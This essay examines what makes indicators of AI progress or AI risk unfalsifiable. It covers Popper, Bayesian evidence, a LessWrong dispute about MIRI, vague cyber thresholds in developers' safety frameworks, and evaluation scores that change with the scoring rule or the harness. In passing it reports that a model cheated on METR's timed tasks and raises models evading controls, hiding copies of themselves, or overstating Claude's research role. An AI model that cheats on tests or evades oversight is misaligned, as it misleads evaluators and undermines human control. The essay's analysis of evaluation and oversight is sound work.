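# What Makes an Indicator of AI Progress or AI Risk Unfalsifiable

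## What makes an indicator falsifiable

An indicator of AI progress or AI risk is an observation that someone offers as a sign that a larger event is closer, more likely or already here. The event is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, or a catastrophe caused by AI. Examples include a benchmark score, the length of task that a model can finish unaided, and an incident in which a model deceives its testers. Forecasters use indicators to revise their estimates, and AI developers write them into published safety policies as triggers for stronger safeguards. Sceptics also offer indicators that AGI is far away, such as a model's repeated failure at a puzzle that children can solve.

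An indicator is useful only if it could have come out differently. A claim is falsifiable when it rules out at least one outcome that people could observe. Many indicators of AI progress and risk rule out nothing, either because they are worded loosely or because people reinterpret them once the result is in. Alarmed forecasters and sceptics both do this.

### The parts of a complete indicator

Most readers could name events that fit the sentence "AI systems are becoming dangerously autonomous". Naming an event that would contradict it is much harder, because the sentence includes no unit for autonomy, no threshold for danger, and no time period.

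A complete version might read, "By 31 December 2027, at least one AI system on public sale will finish 20 or more of a fixed set of 40 software projects, with no human help and within a fixed computing budget. Each project takes professional engineers about 200 hours, and a named testing organisation will publish the ruling." The table lists the parts of that claim and, for each part, how leaving it unstated would let an author deny that the claim had failed.

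| Part | In the example | The escape when it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Number of projects finished | Any impressive behaviour counts as autonomy, and any failure concerns something else |
| Threshold | 20 of 40 | Every score is "already high" or "not yet high", as the defender prefers |
| Date | 31 December 2027 | The event is still on its way |
| Measurement procedure | A fixed set of projects with a published scoring rule | The defender picks whichever test gives the welcome answer |
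| Conditions | Public sale, no human help, fixed budget | The system would have passed with better tools, or passed only because of them |
| Comparison group | Professional engineers | The human standard slides between novice and expert |
| Judge | A named testing organisation | Each side issues its own ruling |

The complete version of the indicator is more precise, but it no longer mentions danger. Someone who worries about autonomous AI could accept the ruling in full and still deny that finished software projects have much to do with that worry. Careful wording can't establish the link between the count and the danger, so that link needs a separate argument.

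Forecasters can quickly check wording with the clairvoyance test, which comes from decision analysis. A claim passes if a clairvoyant who knows the future perfectly, but is bad at guessing what other people mean, could rule on it without asking a question. "Dangerously autonomous" fails because it doesn't specify which systems it covers, how autonomous they must be, or whom they must endanger. The complete version does far better, though the clairvoyant might still ask whether a preview that a company sells to fifty selected firms is "on public sale". Some ambiguity of this kind remains after most drafting, which is one reason to name a judge.

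A claim can pass the clairvoyance test and still be unfalsifiable. A clairvoyant could tell whether "An AI system will hide a working copy of itself in 2027 and nobody will ever find it" came true, but nobody else could ever check. The measurement procedure prevents this problem by tying the claim to something that ordinary people can find out.

Both requirements apply to claims, not concepts, so the term "AGI", like "mammal", is neither falsifiable nor unfalsifiable. The claim "Independent testers will verify an AGI by the end of 2030" can turn out false once its author has defined AGI and named the testers. No observation by any date could contradict "AGI will exist some day", because that claim sets no deadline.

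### Popper's criterion and its critics

The requirement that a claim be refutable goes back to Karl Popper's *Logik der Forschung* (1935), published in English as *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* in 1959. Popper wanted a scientific method that did not rely on induction, the inference from observed cases to general laws, because he accepted David Hume's argument that nobody can justify such inferences without circularity. Lester's *Falsificationism Unfalsified*, a defence of Popper, gives the standard example: no number of white swans can establish that all swans are white, since the statement covers every past, present and future swan, but one black swan contradicts it. On Popper's account, a scientist therefore proposes a conjecture, deduces a prediction and tests it, moving on to another conjecture if the prediction fails. Popper called a conjecture "corroborated" if its prediction succeeded,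 by which he meant only that it had survived the test.

The difficulty with this picture, named after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine, is that a theory rarely yields a prediction by itself. It also needs auxiliary assumptions about the instruments, the surrounding conditions and everything else the deduction depends on. If theory T and auxiliaries A together imply observation O, and O fails to appear, then at least one of T and A is false, but the failure doesn't show which. When Uranus strayed from its calculated orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory, dropped the assumption that they knew all the planets, and found Neptune. When Mercury strayed from its calculated orbit, they tried the same repair and proposed a planet called Vulcan, but no such planet was found, and the error turned out to be in Newton's theory.

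AI forecasts depend on many auxiliary assumptions. If someone predicts the result in the table and the best system finishes 12 projects, the forecaster can blame poor prompting, weak software around the model or a faulty scoring rule. If a sceptic predicted failure and the system finishes 25, the sceptic can say that the solutions had leaked into the training data. Any of these complaints might be correct. Lester argues that blaming an auxiliary assumption is legitimate when there is reason to suspect it, because scientists have to test their tests as well as their theories, and that the adjusted theory then counts as a new one. Popper warned against adjustments made only to escape refutation, and Imre Lakatos later asked whether each adjustment predicted anything new. The practical safeguard for an indicator is to write the suspect assumptions into its conditions before the result arrives.

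Norton (2025), in *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience*, makes the more sweeping objection that falsifiability does not separate science from pseudoscience, because bad theories meet the standard too easily. Nineteenth-century flat-earth maps implied enormous distances between the southern tips of Africa and South America, which any sailor could check. Dowsers make predictions definite enough that a German ministry paid for a trial of 500 dowsers in 1986. Both doctrines are falsifiable, but neither deserves any credit. A Popperian can answer that we should simply reject refuted theories. Norton replies that this would put Newton's physics in the same category as flat-earth theory, even though the evidence of Newton's day supported him and the flat-earthers were contradicting centuries of evidence.

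The criterion also excludes respectable claims. For most of the history of atomism, its defenders held that atoms were too small for anyone to detect, which made the theory unfalsifiable. Norton also discusses the logician Carl Hempel's point that a falsifiable statement can have an unfalsifiable denial. "All electrons are spin one half" is falsifiable, since one exception would refute it. Its denial, "there exists an electron that is not spin one half", is not, because nobody can inspect every electron. It is odd for a statement to count as science while its denial does not. The claim "there is some human ability that AI will never match" has the same form as that denial, since a defender can respond to any ability a machine acquires by pointing to another.

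Norton would judge claims by the strength of the evidence for them, but he still treats a lack of falsifiability as a symptom of a problem. If nothing could count against a proposal, either it has lost contact with experience or its supporters are dodging results that already went against it. Falsifiability seems to deserve the same limited role here. An indicator can specify a threshold, a date and who will judge the result and still be a very poor guide, so falsifiability is only a minimum requirement. If an indicator doesn't meet it, the reason is worth examining.

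### Evidence by degrees

Most evidence about AI neither proves nor refutes anything outright, and probability theory offers a graded version of the same demand. For two rival hypotheses and one observation,

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The odds are the probability of one hypothesis divided by the probability of its rival. Prior odds use the probabilities before the observation, and posterior odds use the probabilities after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true.

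Suppose the first hypothesis is that AI systems will do most AI research by 2030, and the rival is that they will not. A forecaster gives the first a probability of 20 per cent, so the prior odds are 1 to 4. She judges that the software-project indicator would trigger with probability 0.60 if the first hypothesis is true and 0.15 if the rival is, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.60 / 0.15 = 4. If the indicator triggers, the odds become 1 to 1 and her probability rises to 50 per cent. If the date passes without a trigger, the likelihood ratio is 0.40 / 0.85, or about 0.47, and her probability falls to about 10.5 per cent. By her estimates, the indicator has a 24 per cent chance of triggering, so her expected probability after the test is 0.24 × 50 plus 0.76 × 10.5, or 20 per cent, the same as before it. Anyone who reasons this way cannot expect in advance that a test will, on average, move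 their probability in the direction they favour.

By contrast, the indicator "within a year, a new model will do something that surprises its developers" would not change the forecaster's odds. The forecaster thinks this 95 per cent likely whether or not AI will be doing most AI research by 2030, so the likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.95 = 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 4. If no surprise comes, the ratio is 0.05 / 0.05, which is also 1, and the odds still stay the same. The statement has a date, could turn out false, and would pass the clairvoyance test if "surprises" were defined more precisely, but it is useless for choosing between these two hypotheses, however striking the event would be.

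Popper's refutation is the limiting case, in which the theory gives the observed outcome a probability of zero, so the ratio is zero. Lester rejects the graded scheme, arguing that any finite set of observations is a vanishing fraction of what a universal theory covers and so cannot make the theory more probable. That objection is weaker against a forecast of one dated event than against a law about all swans. A more practical worry is that the 0.60 and the 0.15 are judgements. A forecaster who chooses them after seeing the result can produce any ratio she likes, so they need to be written down beforehand.

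### The exchange between Kokotajlo and Randall

A dispute on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, shows how two careful people can mean different things by "unfalsifiable". On 29 May 2024, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024) published a communications strategy that aimed to persuade major powers to shut down frontier AI development. Matthew Barnett replied that MIRI's researchers rarely made novel predictions about what would happen before the catastrophe they expected, so their theories appeared unfalsifiable. He and two co-authors renewed the criticism in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), arguing against Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI.

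Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who shares much of MIRI's outlook, thought that Barnett was misusing the word. In the thread beneath MIRI's post, he called falsifiability "a symmetric two-place relation". On his account, calling theory X unfalsifiable is shorthand for saying that X and some rival Y make the same predictions, so Y is exactly as unfalsifiable as X. It is therefore invalid, he thought, to argue "X is unfalsifiable, therefore not X". The honest statement is that one prefers Y on prior grounds and expects no evidence that would change that preference. In the case of AI, he thought that MIRI's theories and the reassuring alternatives make the same predictions until it is nearly too late to act. He regarded this as bad luck for everyone, not as evidence against either theory.

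Kokotajlo still found the concept useful for judging people. Fortune-tellers and pundits avoid predictions that differ from what their listeners already expect, while good forecasters look for such differences and bet on them. By that measure, he rated MIRI above the average intellectual but below some others who work on AI risk.

Martin Randall answered that falsifiability is not symmetric, giving the example of two theories, "Jesus will come again" and "Jesus will not come again". A return tomorrow would confirm the first and refute the second, but no finite period without a return would refute either. Randall added a theory that the sky could be green or not green, which no observation could contradict. He preferred to call theories that make identical predictions "indistinguishable", as physicists do with rival interpretations of quantum mechanics, and pointed out that Barnett had used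 "unfalsifiable" in its ordinary sense.

Kokotajlo replied that the prophecy's believers must give some probability to a return tomorrow, so each uneventful day is slight evidence against them, and enough such days amount to a refutation. The strength of that evidence depends on how widely a believer spreads the probability. If a believer spreads it evenly over the next 1,000 years, a century without a return has a probability of 0.9, against practically 1 for an unbeliever, so the likelihood ratio is 0.9. If the believer spreads it over a million years, the ratio is 0.9999, and the same century is almost no evidence. An undated prophecy leaves the spread open, so its defender can lengthen it as the wait goes on. Kokotajlo's reply therefore works only against someone who has committed to a distribution of dates, which Randall's prophet has not done.

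He also objected that the ordinary definition is too strict. If "falsifiable" means that some observation would logically contradict the theory, then mainstream cosmology is unfalsifiable, because it allows a minute probability that random fluctuations produce a mind with any possible experiences. Randall replied that cosmologists assume they are not such minds, and that under this assumption their theories do rule out some observations. This is a milder form of Duhem and Quine's point that a theory can be refuted only together with its background assumptions. Whether an observation counts against the theory itself therefore depends on whether the disputants agree to hold those assumptions fixed.

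Kokotajlo and Randall were describing different problems. Kokotajlo's concerns a pair of theories. Both may be precise and dated, yet every observation available before the event has a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning the two theories give it the same probability. Rewording either theory doesn't help, so the solution is to find an observation on which they disagree, if there is one. Randall's problem concerns a single claim, worded so that evidence could confirm it but not refute it. Its author can fix this by adding a date or a threshold. His example from MIRI's own record was a 2007 essay on the power of intelligence, from which he drew predictions such as "an AI can be charismatic". He thought these predictions had aged very well, but they were unfalsifiable, since an uncharismatic chatbot in 2025 would not have ruled out that some other AI could be charismatic.

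Another participant in the MIRI thread, posting as TurnTrout, used the odds formula against MIRI's supporters. If observations had made MIRI's researchers more confident over the years, those observations must have been more likely under their theory than under its rivals, and different observations should have made them less confident. The theory was therefore open to evidence, and its defenders could not count recent AI progress in its favour while denying that it predicted anything. A commenter replied that reasoning alone can change a belief, since mathematicians learn new things without observing anything. TurnTrout agreed, having limited the argument to empirical evidence. With that limit, the argument holds, and it applies to sceptics too. Anyone who became more doubtful of AI risk after watching chatbots behave well must be able to say what behaviour would have made them less doubtful.

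### Why unfalsifiable does not mean false

A claim can be untestable in several ways. Some claims are untestable in principle, because no observation could ever bear on them. Norton gives the example of parallel universes that never touch ours. Others are untestable in practice, because the test would be too expensive or too dangerous. String theory's predictions differ from those of established physics only at energies that experimenters may never reach, and a decisive test of the claim that no safeguard could contain an AI more capable than all of humanity would be too dangerous to run. Other claims can't be tested yet but might be testable later.

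For almost three centuries, Copernicus's astronomy could not yet be tested on one important point. If the Earth moves around the Sun, nearby stars should appear to shift against more distant ones over the year, an effect called parallax, but observers saw no shift. Copernicus answered that the stars were much farther away than people had supposed. His answer was reasonable, though it sounds like an excuse, because nobody then knew the distance to the stars, as Lester points out, so there was no reason to privilege the older guess. Neither the Sun-centred nor the Earth-centred theory could be tested on this point until stellar parallax could be measured. Friedrich Bessel published such a measurement in 1838, which showed that Copernicus had been right about the Earth's motion.

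Vojta Kovarik, an AI researcher, asked LessWrong's readers for more examples of theories that are now known to be true but that nobody could have tested in some earlier period or imaginable setting. His own example was people who had spent their whole lives in a bunker. They would conclude that things fall down, and would find Newton's idea that all masses attract one another strange and impossible to test. A reader objected that the bunker's inhabitants could test it, if they thought to look, by hanging up heavy weights and measuring the faint pull between them, as Henry Cavendish did in 1798. Some claims that seem untestable have just had too little effort spent on testing them. A stronger example came from cosmology. In roughly 100 billion years, the expansion of the universe will have carried all distant galaxies out of sight. Astronomers living then will see a single island of stars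 and will have no way to test the true hypothesis that billions of other galaxies exist.

Kovarik's interest was in AI. In the MIRI thread he argued that a sufficiently strong pursuit of almost any goal might lead to human extinction in the real world, while every environment simple enough for a conclusive experiment would lack the features that make this so. He, Chris van Merwijk and Ida Mattsson also made this argument in a paper. He accepted that suspicion of unfalsifiable claims is usually a sound habit and a good defence against conspiracy theories. But that suspicion is not evidence about the claim itself. If two rival theories agree on everything observable, a rule that penalised untestable claims would have to penalise both, leaving their relative odds unchanged. Those odds then depend on the priors and the arguments behind them. Someone who gives an untestable claim a probability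 of 95 per cent, or of 1 per cent, has to defend that figure without help from any indicator.

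## Missing thresholds and missing measurement procedures

An indicator can lack a threshold, a measurement procedure or both. A town that measures its river every morning but has never decided what level counts as a flood has no threshold, so its readings can't trigger an alarm or show that an official is wrong to insist that all is well. Another town has resolved to evacuate "when the river is dangerously high" but has no gauge to measure it. It evacuates when the mayor says so, and nobody outside the mayor's office can show that the alarm came too early or too late.

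AI developers' published safety policies, or frontier safety frameworks, are a good place to look for both gaps because the developers wrote them as commitments. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the leading companies promised in Seoul to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate precautions. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. Outsiders can hardly show that a company violated a commitment if they can't tell when it applies.

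### The cyber-attack thresholds of three developers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for cyber attack, High and Critical. A model that reaches High must have safeguards before release. At Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, and promises to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has one cyber threshold. Anthropic dropped the cyber category in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026).

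| Policy and level | What the model must be able to do | Words that need a ruling | Who rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Automate whole cyber operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or automate the discovery and use of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | Reasonably hardened, operationally relevant | OpenAI, advised by an internal group |
| OpenAI, Critical | Develop zero-day exploits in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out novel attacks from a high-level goal | Many, hardened, all severity levels, novel | OpenAI, advised by an internal group |
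| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level 1 | Provide "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale" | Sufficient, high impact, severe | Google DeepMind, with outside experts "as needed" |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 | No threshold | None | Nobody |

A hardened system is one its owner has secured against attack. A zero-day exploit is a way to attack software through a flaw its maker doesn't yet know about. Uplift is the extra help a model gives an attacker.

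None of these thresholds includes a number. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it uses those numbers to choose which risks to track, not to decide when a model has crossed a threshold. Google DeepMind does not quantify "severe".

Google DeepMind's wording also requires assessors to estimate something nobody can observe directly. "Additional" harm means harm beyond what would occur without generative AI, so they have to subtract one expected harm from another. Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm as the number of attacks, times the chance that each succeeds, times the damage from each success. They cite an early 2026 estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If a model raised that damage by 5 per cent, the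 extra harm could be between $5 billion and $50 billion a year, and a reader couldn't look up whether Google DeepMind would call either figure severe. OpenAI's thresholds depend on what a model can do, regardless of the harm that follows, so a model could meet OpenAI's High threshold without triggering Google DeepMind's, as Anterola and colleagues point out.

Both companies use more definite thresholds than this wording suggests. OpenAI runs automated tests with "indicative thresholds", which are scores chosen in advance as signs that a model may have reached High or Critical. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its main threshold, to allow for progress between assessments. Neither framework includes the values, and publishing them would not be enough to show whether a model had reached the main threshold. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group combines the scores with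 other information, using what the company calls "holistic judgment". When a Google DeepMind model reaches an alert threshold, the company may conclude that the model is still far from dangerous and change the alert threshold. This can be sensible if the test turned out to be too easy, but someone who has seen neither the old value nor the new one can't tell whether the company changed it for that reason or to avoid an unwelcome result.

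Published scores are hard to interpret without those values. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27 per cent in August 2025 on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the contestant breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve hidden text. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 per cent in November, as Axios reported in *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). The score had nearly tripled in three months, and OpenAI responded cautiously by planning as though each new model could reach High. But the framework connects no score to the threshold, so a reader couldn't tell whether 76 per cent was just short of High, well past it or largely irrelevant to it.

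A company can find that a model has met a threshold even when it has published no procedure for measuring it. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra met the Critical cyber threshold, having earlier written in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule this out. The finding obliged OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards, so it is evidence against the suspicion that companies will never apply a vague threshold to themselves. But the announcement doesn't match the wording of OpenAI's framework. The framework requires exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", while the announcement describes a model that can exploit unknown flaws in "many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". The announcement omits the severity levels and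 the word "critical", and a model that needs no guidance at each step might still need some human help. OpenAI was probably just writing for a general audience, but the same model could meet one description and not the other. An outsider who thought that Astra, or an earlier model, had crossed the threshold sooner would have no published test to show it.

Anthropic's policy is a clearer example of a missing threshold. Version 2.2 described the ability to greatly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive cyber attacks as a potentially serious risk, but added that "the exact Capability Threshold and the Required Safeguards are not clear at present". Version 3.0 removed the category without specifying either. Anterola and colleagues observe that Anthropic still evaluates cyber ability, but its policy doesn't commit it to triggering safeguards in response. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026),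 published in August, lists changes since its previous report, including updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, but no cyber threshold.

Anthropic has many measurements of its models' cyber abilities. It tested Claude Opus 5.5 five times on each of the ten challenges in CyScenarioBench, which require a model to plan and carry out a multistage cyber operation. With the safeguards that Anthropic applies to security teams it has approved for attack simulations, Opus 5.5 completed 34 of the 50 trials, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). With its ordinary safeguards, Anthropic blocked every trial at the first prompt. Anthropic therefore restricts who can use these abilities, but no published capability threshold would have obliged it to act on these results, even if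 the model had completed all 50 trials.

Some of this wording may soon change. OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but does not appear to have published a replacement by the start of December. OpenAI's companion *Frontier Governance Framework* also defines cyber risk qualitatively, with phrases such as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes safety reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use and then to release. At each stage, the company evaluates whether its protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access.

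Google DeepMind (2025) announced in September 2025 that it had sharpened its threshold definitions. Its April 2026 revision raised the recommended security for models at the cyber threshold but did not change the threshold's wording. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the revision but found that the framework still relied on internal judgment, with limited external accountability.

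### SaferAI's assessment of twelve frameworks

The same vagueness extends well beyond cyber attack. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, which assesses AI companies' risk management, scored twelve developers' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. For each company on each criterion, 780 assessments in all, they published a score, quotations from the framework, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

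In their ideal framework, the company first states its risk tolerance, meaning the greatest probability and severity of harm it will accept. It then pairs thresholds, so that if a measure of the model's danger reaches one level, a measure of the safeguards must reach another. If the safeguards can't reach that level, the company pauses development or deployment. For each pair, the company must also argue that the safeguards would keep the remaining risk within its tolerance.

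The actual frameworks fell far short, scoring from 8 per cent (Cohere) to 34 per cent (Anthropic), with a median of 18 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining its risk tolerance. The assessors found that thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. A company that states no tolerance still sets one in practice when it decides which safeguards are enough, but outsiders can't easily examine it or notice when the company relaxes it.

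Stelling and colleagues concede that low scores may be natural because the field is young, while the industries they used for comparison have had decades of practice. They also acknowledge that a company's documents may not match its conduct, that they checked whether commitments were present and not how good they were, and that scoring involves subjective judgment. The assessment predates version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's, so its scores may not describe the frameworks now in force.

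The SaferAI score has no pass mark. A score of 18 per cent shows that a framework lacks most of what the assessors were looking for, but not whether it is inadequate. Their comparison with a "peer ceiling" is more informative. A company that matched the best practice among the twelve on each criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. This comparison uses only commitments that some AI company has already made, so it doesn't depend on whether AI companies should already resemble nuclear operators.

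### How the scoring rule decides the verdict

Even if a developer published an exact threshold, the verdict could still depend on choices made during measurement. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. METR gives the model tasks of many lengths and estimates the time horizon from a curve fitted to the successes and failures. In June 2026, METR measured OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and obtained 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated.

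An evaluator can count a cheated run as a failure, count it as a success, or leave it out. Counting it as a failure can only lower the estimate, and counting it as a success can only raise it. The table compares METR's three values with three hypothetical thresholds.

| Time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | Threshold of 10 hours | Threshold of 40 hours | Threshold of 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.3 hours | Reached | Not reached | Not reached |
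| 71 hours | Reached | Reached | Not reached |
| More than 270 hours | Reached | Reached | Reached |

With a threshold of 40 hours, whether the indicator triggers depends entirely on the scoring rule. Only the 10-hour threshold gives the same result under every rule. The highest value is at least roughly 24 times the lowest, a difference that would represent about a year and a half of progress if time horizons doubled every four months. A sceptic could accurately quote METR's figure of 11.3 hours, and an alarmed forecaster could just as accurately quote its figure of 270.

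The right scoring rule depends on the purpose. A model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task, which is a good reason to record a failure. But it might have been able to do the task honestly if cheating had been impossible, so a failure could understate its ability. Someone who wants to know how much useful work a company can delegate should probably count cheating as failure. Someone worried about a model that evades controls may care more about the cheating itself, which a time horizon was never meant to measure. The rule's author has to choose it to fit the question and write it down before seeing the three values.

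METR also warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. So even if everybody agreed about cheating, neither the 71-hour nor the 270-hour estimate could establish that the model passed the 40-hour threshold. A forecaster who proposed "40 hours on METR's test" would have supplied a quantity, a threshold and a named judge, but METR still couldn't judge the forecast reliably, because the threshold is outside the range that its current tasks can measure dependably.

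The software around the model can matter as much as the scoring. In September 2026, ARC Prize, an organisation that runs tests of reasoning, scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. A model receives each puzzle, keeps track of what it has tried and makes its moves through software called a harness. On a single day, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's standard harness, which ARC Prize uses to compare models from different companies, and 99.9 per cent with a harness that had features OpenAI had designed for managing the model's working context.

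Either score could be the right one to use. The standard harness allows a fairer comparison between models, while a tailored harness may better show what a determined user could get out of this one. OpenAI's framework commits it to testing dangerous abilities with the "best presently-available scaffolds" (scaffolds are software of this kind), and on that principle the higher score would count. If a sceptic had predicted, without naming a harness, that no model would reach 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026, the sceptic could claim to have been right and an opponent could claim a refutation, because the wording of the prediction would support both.

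A threshold also has to specify which safeguards are active during the test. In the CyScenarioBench trials, Opus 5.5 completed none of the 50 attempts with ordinary safeguards, 4 with the safeguards for approved defensive work, and 34 with those for approved attack simulations. If the threshold were success in half the trials, only the last result would cross it. OpenAI handles this fairly well by promising to test a version of the model that almost never refuses dangerous requests. But a developer can specify a good deal about the test without stating what score would cross the threshold.

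### A common measure without a limit

OpenAI made a more ambitious proposal in November 2026. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity, and stay within them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a text of N tokens,

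log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N),

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would score zero, so lower is better.

OpenAI published perplexity values for its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. They fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and to about 0.76 when its models began to solve long-standing open mathematics problems consistently, as Hindustan Times reported in *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. But the proposal named no limit. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* again endorsed thresholds based on perplexity and other evaluations, and again gave no value. According to International Business Times Australia, Reuters noted that Pachocki had not specified the milestone, how anyone would measure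 it or who would verify it.

Even if developers chose a limit, they would still need a procedure for measuring against it. Suppose they agree to stop once log-perplexity falls below 0.80, and two companies have models that predict a sample equally well, with negative log-probabilities that add up to 760 for each model. One company's software divides the sample into 1,000 tokens, for an average of 0.76 per token, so that company must stop. The other's divides it into 900 tokens, for an average of 0.84, so that company may continue. Measuring per character would fix this, but the companies would also need a common text that none of them had trained on.

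Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare across laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning (InfoCom, *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*, 2026, citing TechCrunch). Third parties also can't verify the values, because OpenAI calculated them on its internal code. The proposal may still be a useful start, since other companies can dispute and improve a published series, unlike the unpublished "indicative thresholds".

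### Numbers that depend on an unobserved baseline

Even a threshold with a number and a reliable test can lack a procedure if the number compares the world with one that never existed. For automated AI research, Anthropic has used the criterion of a sustained twofold speed-up in AI progress attributable to AI. The speed-up is a ratio:

speed-up = progress actually made ÷ progress that people would have made in the same period without AI.

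Suppose a company's models gain 12 points in a year on some index of capability. If its researchers would have achieved 6 points without AI, the speed-up is 2 and the company has met the criterion, but if they would have achieved 8, the speed-up is only 1.5. The company can measure the 12 points, but it has to estimate what its researchers would have achieved without AI. It could extrapolate from earlier years, but its staff and computing power will have grown since then, and its researchers may already have been using AI. It could ask researchers how much time AI saves them, but they may be wrong. It could also take AI away from some teams for a few weeks, but that would be expensive and would reveal little about the effect over a whole year. Two honest estimates could easily fall on opposite sides of 2, and "sustained" doesn't specify how long the speed-up must last.

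The other developers choose baselines that are easier to observe. One form of OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is reached when AI causes a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustainably for several months. Progress in 2024 is on record, but OpenAI explains "generational" only by an example, the step from its o1 model to o3, and someone still has to judge whether AI caused the acceleration. Google DeepMind refers to AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" through the use of its models, but doesn't specify how large the acceleration must be.

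The threshold can also change over time. Anthropic updated its threshold for automated AI research between one *Risk Report* and the next. Revision is reasonable when a company learns more, but "Anthropic's threshold has not been reached" means something different after the change, so anyone following the indicator has to record which version they used.

Anthropic has also published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude leads. By its account, the share rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic disclosed that its own models made these ratings, and models from the same family as Claude might overstate its role. If a rater correctly identified every project Claude led but also wrongly credited it with one in ten of the others, it would report about 26 per cent when the true share was 18 per cent.

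A constant bias in the ratings can't explain much of the rise, although a change in the rating model or in the kind of work could. The same bias would have produced a figure of at least 10 per cent in February, and Anthropic reported less than 1 per cent. People without a stake in the result could check this by rating a random sample of projects from both months. The index would still not establish a twofold speed-up, because a company could hand a quarter of its research to Claude and progress no faster than before.

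### The reply that the science is too young

Developers respond to the demand for definite thresholds by saying that assessing risk still requires judgment. Google DeepMind writes that the science of AI risk assessment is still developing, so its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". OpenAI expects that interpreting any shared standard will "inevitably require some degree of judgment". They worry that a figure fixed too early would tie a company to a poor test. If the threshold is too low, the company wastes effort on harmless models and people learn to ignore warnings, but if it is too high, everyone feels safe until it is too late to prevent harm.

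The evidence gives this reply some support. A company that had adopted a 40-hour time horizon would now have three verdicts on GPT-5.6 Sol and no dependable measurement in the relevant range. Outsiders who want numbers face the same problem. Anterola and colleagues tried to derive common thresholds but found too little evidence to support a figure for biological weapons. Even their cyber calculation uses parameter values that they describe as their own priors, chosen for illustration.

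But the immaturity of the science can't explain why developers withhold numbers they already use. OpenAI says it sets its indicative thresholds in advance. If the science is good enough for OpenAI to choose those scores and consult them before a release, it is good enough for OpenAI to publish them as provisional. OpenAI may have other reasons for secrecy: it reserves the right to redact its disclosures to protect intellectual property or safety, and details of a biological test could conceivably help an attacker. A company would have to justify withholding information on those grounds for each test separately.

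For self-improvement, OpenAI set its threshold at a factor of five and Anthropic at a factor of two, although the science of measuring research speed is hardly more advanced than that of testing cyber attacks. Both evidently think a rough number is sometimes better than none, and neither has explained why cyber attack is different.

The reply also rests on too narrow a reading of the critics' demand. Stelling and colleagues object to thresholds without measurable conditions, and they accept either quantitative or qualitative ones. A developer could name the test, the harness, how it will treat cheating and an outside assessor, and leave the final judgement to that assessor. None of this requires a mature science. The judgement would still be partly subjective, but outsiders could see what the company had looked at and disagree on specific grounds.

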